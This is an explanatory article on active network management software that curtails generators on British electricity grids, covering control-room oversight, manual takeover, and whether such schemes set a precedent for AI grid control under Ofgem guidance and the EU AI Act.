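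A schedule can't respond to the actual state of the line, so it wastes energy on a spring day when demand happens to be high and gives no extra protection when a circuit fails. Live control avoids both problems but needs measurements and a communications link. Avangrid's utilities in New York have tested live control with software from Smarter Grid Solutions. Most American schemes are pilots or recent projects, and none has an operating record as long as Orkney's to show how much energy generators lose over many years.

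### From tens of sites to hundreds of thousands of homes

UK Power Networks' 78 flexible sites total 853 MW, an average of about 11 MW each. A DNO would need to control about 170,000 homes exporting 5 kW each to match that capacity.

With 78 sites, engineers can test every controller before it connects, specify its radio link and telephone the owner when something goes wrong. The DNO can also give each site a place in a LIFO queue and estimate its losses. The DNO can't do this for 170,000 homes, so it has to rely on certified equipment, ordinary installers and household broadband. A common limit for everyone on a street is more practical than a queue at that scale, and the DNO has to plan for some homes not responding. If 5% of them (8,500 homes) fail to respond, about 43 MW stays on the network.

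Smaller generators are also less likely to be measured. National Grid DSO has live measurements from every generator connected at 33 kV or above but from only 68% of those at 11 kV, and considers the cost of covering the rest disproportionate. It also has 309,200 household devices registered on its flexibility platform. Those households have volunteered to change their demand or output for payment, so the DNO loses some flexibility if a device doesn't respond to an instruction. Exceeding an export limit is more serious because it can overload the network, and the DNO may have no meter at the home to detect it.

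## What the software may do and what people keep

The distribution network operator approves a short list of orders in advance, and the software may send them only to customers who have agreed to obey them. No engineer approves each order before it goes out, whether the scheme controls 78 sites or 170,000 homes.

### The orders the software can give

At NGED, the list for a generator's real power is as follows:

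| Order | What the generator must do | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Lower setpoint | Reduce output to that level | No lower than zero |
| Higher setpoint | Nothing, but output may rise | No higher than the agreed export capacity |
| Stage 1 | Cut output to a fixed level | A level agreed beforehand |
| Stage 2 | Trip | Only the equipment that the contract makes controllable |

This authority comes from the contract. Hood requires every connection agreement to oblige the customer to respond to the setpoints and to both stages. If a site has a firm 10 MW wind farm and a flexible 5 MW extension, the software can trip only the extension. When a customer connects through a smaller network company, such as one that runs the wires on a business park, NGED sends the order to that company, whose own scheme passes it on and reports back.

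The software can't make a turbine produce power, and it can't curtail a neighbouring generator with a firm connection, even where that would relieve the overloaded line while wasting less energy. It also can't change the queue or send power by another route. NGED treats automatic changeover between circuits and remote switching as separate kinds of scheme.

In one early British scheme, the software set the limit itself. *Integration of Active Network Management into the Distribution Control Room Environment* (Hay, 2012) compares Orkney with this scheme, at Skegness on the east coast of England. People chose the formula, and the software applied it to readings from two weather stations to calculate how much current a pair of 132 kV lines could carry, which depends partly on how much the wind cools the conductors. The software then updated the rating and the alarm thresholds in the control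 room without alerting anyone to the change.

### What the control room keeps

The engineers who oversee Orkney's network work in Perth, several hundred miles from the islands. Hay worked with Smarter Grid Solutions to connect the ANM scheme to the engineers' control room. The engineers settled on four manual actions: enable the scheme, disable it, enable a generator's site, and disable a site, which cuts its output to zero. They didn't ask to approve curtailment or to choose setpoints.

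Their alarms reflect the same division of work. An indication only changes what the screen shows, whereas an engineer has to acknowledge an alarm.

| Event on Orkney | What the control room receives | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| The scheme starts trimming | Indication | Non-urgent |
| A generator doesn't respond to an order | Alarm | Non-urgent |
| Somebody disables the scheme | Alarm and indication | Non-urgent |
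| The scheme trips a generator | Alarm | Urgent |
| The scheme trips every generator in a zone | Alarm and indication | Urgent |

Ordinary curtailment needs no human response, even afterwards. If a generator does not follow a curtailment order, an alarm goes off in the control room, and staff must acknowledge it and take action. The alarm is non-urgent because it is only an initial warning.

NGED's engineers keep more direct control. In SCADA mode they can send setpoints by hand, site by site. This is most useful before planned work, when the engineers know that a circuit is about to go out of service but the software may not have that information. Hood says the designer can have the scheme read the switching schedule, have an engineer enter the outage into the scheme, or have an engineer curtail the generators manually before the switching starts.

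People also set the ratings, margins and order of curtailment, and they investigate the logs when a generator keeps losing output for no obvious reason. Before each outage on Orkney, they have to work out which ANM generators can stay connected. Hay found that the scheme had made this planning more complicated.

### Could a person take over?

Control engineers must still be able to run the network if an ANM scheme fails. Hay argues that to do this they need to know how the scheme behaves and recognise when it is going wrong. They get little practice, because the scheme normally runs without their input. Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026) lists loss of skills among the unintended consequences that companies should consider before adopting AI. The same concern applies to automation with fixed rules.

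No person could replace an intertrip, which has to finish within 300 milliseconds. Trimming is slower, but a person would still struggle to keep up. Suppose the flexible capacity in the invented district belonged to a dozen small sites, and an engineer needed 30 seconds to work out and send each setpoint. One round would take six minutes, and the flow could rise by 15 MW before it finished, at the district's worst-case rate of 2.5 MW a minute.

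An engineer could control the flexible wind farm without the software, but less precisely. In the original version of the district, the export limit is 20 MW, the firm wind farms can produce 25 MW and the flexible one 10 MW. If the software fails one evening and the engineer is confident that demand will stay above 10 MW until morning, a single setpoint of 5 MW is safe all night, because 25 + 5 − 10 = 20 MW. The software would have allowed the flexible wind farm its full 10 MW whenever the firm wind farms' output dropped to 20 MW. If the engineer can't rule out demand falling to 5 MW, the setpoint has to be zero.

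A person can take over only by setting the generators to a cautious fixed level, which is close to what the failsafe does. The main advantage of having a person there is that they can set a level above zero if a forecast justifies it.

To make the network safe, an engineer who switches off the controller also has to limit or disable the generators, because if they kept running, nothing would hold the flow down. At Skegness the fallback was simpler, because disabling the scheme returned the lines to their standard rating.

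Hay also reported that control room staff had suggested a separate desk for generators and ANM as schemes multiply. Spain's transmission operator already had a control centre just for wind.

### How the software earned its authority

SSE introduced the Orkney scheme gradually. After the 2006 wind farm trial, engineers had to decide what control room staff should see and do. Hay turned this work into an eight-step procedure that starts by describing how the scheme operates and fails, and ends with a review in service. SSE and Smarter Grid Solutions repeated the steps several times, revising the alarms and the display, before the scheme went live in November 2009.

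The control engineers received a manual with a diagram of what to do after each alarm. Smarter Grid Solutions ran training in small groups so that everyone could attend, and demonstrated likely scenarios on an offline copy of the display. The engineers later said these sessions were the most useful part of the process.

Hay went back after almost three years, when the scheme controlled nine sites with a total of 13 MW. It had worked exactly as specified. It had curtailed generators several times because a line was at capacity, and more often because a communication link had failed. The engineers were satisfied overall, although they had built a second display they found easier to read.

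This evidence is useful but not independent, because Hay had helped to introduce the scheme. Hay also notes that none of the four ANM schemes then running in Britain was yet operating close to its design limits, so the engineers' early confidence came from a period when the software had to intervene relatively little.

Hay built a simulated control room to test busier networks. Every second it calculates the flows on a model of the Orkney network and passes the results through a copy of SSE's SCADA database. A DNO could use a tool like this to see how a new controller handles outages or extra generators before it controls real generators.

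NGED now has formal checks under Hood's standard. The designer must agree the control room's requirements at least six weeks before commissioning, record an assessment of the design, and keep the test results. A significant change to the scheme, the network or a customer's site requires an updated assessment. When NGED issued the standard in June 2023, it planned to audit at least one ANM scheme in each of its licence areas six months later. The standard is less clear about older schemes, because one passage calls for an assessment of all of them, while another says only that NGED may reassess them.

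Staff need authorisation too. SSEN's *Operational Training, Assessment, and Authorisation of Persons* (2026) has a separate section on control engineers.

### Is ANM a precedent for AI control of grids?

Someone who wants AI to control more of the grid could point to ANM. Since 2009, software has sent binding instructions to power plants in Britain without a person approving each one, and DNOs have extended the practice from a few wind turbines to hundreds of megawatts. This is a good counterexample to the objection that a person must approve every action on a power network.

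Active network management (ANM) is a weaker precedent for trusting a controller that nobody can fully explain, because engineers wrote ANM's rules and can read them. Ofgem makes a similar distinction, saying that AI systems "cannot be fully tested, nor completely explained", whereas conventional software may be.

Engineers can't fully test even conventional software on a real network. Twenty circuit breakers, each open or closed, have 2²⁰, or about a million, possible arrangements, before counting different levels of wind and demand. In its standard, NGED assumes that its software will sometimes encounter an arrangement that the designers didn't anticipate. On Shetland, engineers could read every rule but still missed the feedback between the controller and Sullom Voe power station.

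Readable rules did make the fault much easier to repair, though. Once the engineers understood the feedback, they could see which terms caused it and write a rule that avoided it. With a neural network, they would probably have had to retrain it and then check whether its behaviour had changed elsewhere.

A second difference is that ANM mostly reduces output, so its typical mistake wastes energy without endangering a line. But the software also lifts limits on generators, and doing so at the wrong moment can overload a line. Many reductions at once could also threaten the national frequency. Still, a controller that could also reroute power or disconnect towns could do harm in many more ways.

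The cost of mistakes also falls mainly on generators that agreed to curtailment, whereas most customers of a grid-wide controller would have made no such agreement. Even the generators' consent counts for less when their alternative was to pay millions for reinforcement. They also agreed to be curtailed when the network is full, not to bear unlimited losses from faulty software.

The last difference, independent protection, is easy to exaggerate. The relays that clear short circuits may not respond to a moderate overload, and Hood doesn't require every scheme to have backup overload protection. In this respect NGED already trusts the software more than the objection assumes, although it limits the damage a failure could do by capping the overload that could occur with the scheme off.

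### What a learned controller could show

A learned controller could meet several of these conditions even if nobody understands how it works. A few lines of ordinary code can keep every setpoint between zero and the agreed capacity. The panel at the generator's site can apply the same failsafe whatever software runs at the control centre. A load flow can check each order, and fixed code can divide the reduction among generators in LIFO order, so that the contracts still determine which generators lose output.

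A learned forecast is probably safest to introduce first in a part of the calculation where a mistake has a small, known effect. The example line from earlier has a limit of 20 MW and a trim margin of 1.75 MW, which allows for the fastest credible rise in flow. On a calm night, the forecast might predict a much slower rise and reduce the margin. If fixed code keeps the margin at 1 MW or more, trimming starts no later than 19 MW. A bad forecast could then let the flow reach at most 19 + 1.75 = 20.75 MW, less than 4% over the limit, until the trim takes effect. The generators could use up to 0.75 MW more of the line.

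Before giving such a controller any authority, a DNO could run it alongside the existing scheme and record its orders without sending them. Ofgem suggests comparing an AI system's behaviour with that of a conventional system, a different AI system or a digital twin (a simulated copy of the network) to notice when it drifts.

A trial without errors is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the controller makes a decision every five minutes, it makes about 105,000 a year. By a standard statistical rule, if none of *n* independent decisions is dangerous, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. A perfect year therefore rules out only a rate of more than about three dangerous decisions a year. The evidence is weaker still because consecutive decisions are very similar, and the year may not include the rare outage that would expose a fault. The same arithmetic applies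 to a scheme with fixed rules, but engineers can also inspect those rules.

Change control would also need to be stricter. If the controller kept learning in service, the version in use would soon differ from the one that passed the tests. The DNO could prevent this by freezing the controller and treating any retraining as a significant change that requires a new assessment.

The hardest condition to meet is that the control room must be able to recognise a failure. Engineers can learn that a fixed scheme trims at 18.25 MW, and become suspicious if it doesn't. An unusual order from a learned controller might be a mistake or a good response to something they haven't noticed. Ofgem warns that, without additional checks, faulty operation of such systems can be impossible to distinguish from normal operation. The load flow would show whether an order was safe in the model, but not whether it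 was needed.

### AI rules in Britain and the EU

Britain has guidance on AI in electricity networks but no separate licence or approval for it. Ofgem published the second edition of its guidance on 13 May 2026, a year after the first. The guidance sets out good practice to supplement existing duties, and Ofgem considers the existing rules adequate for now. At the time, Ofgem planned to decide in June on a technical sandbox, where companies could test AI before live use, and to ask for views on AI assurance in the summer.

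Ofgem's guidance defines AI broadly, as computer systems that perform tasks usually requiring human intelligence. It distinguishes AI from software that has a well-defined task and doesn't depend on training, such as ANM with fixed rules. Ofgem considers established testing and good software engineering suitable for ANM of this kind. Its examples of AI include reinforcement learning, the method behind the simulated controllers described earlier. Where AI controls physical equipment, Ofgem recommends guardrails that keep the system in a safe state, and operators trained to notice faulty operation and intervene. It mentions inappropriate shutdowns that cascade as a possible harm.

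The EU's AI Act sets binding rules, which don't govern British networks but could affect a British company that sells control software in the EU. Under recital 12 of the Act, the definition of AI should not cover systems that carry out operations automatically using rules defined solely by people. A trim threshold with a LIFO list fits that exclusion well, but a controller that worked out its own rule by trial and error would not fit it.

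For AI in electricity supply, the strictest obligations depend on whether the system is a "safety component". According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the European Commission's draft guidelines, the system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and the authorities must have designated the company using it as a critical entity. Tools that only improve efficiency or cost are excluded.

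The Commission's examples don't make clear whether a learned curtailment controller is high-risk under the AI Act. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*, a demand forecast used to optimise the grid isn't high-risk if other systems handle the core safety functions. A tool that warns the control centre of a likely outage and leaves the decision to an operator isn't high-risk either. The examples of anomaly detection are harder to reconcile, because it is high-risk when it supports decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns, but not when it flags anomalies for an operator to check.

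A controller that curtails generators to prevent an overload is probably a safety component, because it acts without waiting for an operator and often nothing else would prevent a moderate overload. A learned forecast that only adjusts the margin, with fixed code enforcing a minimum, is more likely to count as an optimisation tool. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding in any case, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Consultation on the draft ran until 23 June 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

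The obligations don't apply yet. The EU postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July.

Systems in use before the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald, although those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private network company could therefore install a learned controller in 2027 and initially avoid the obligations. Such controllers need retraining as the network changes, so a regulator might have to decide whether retraining alone counts as a significant design change.
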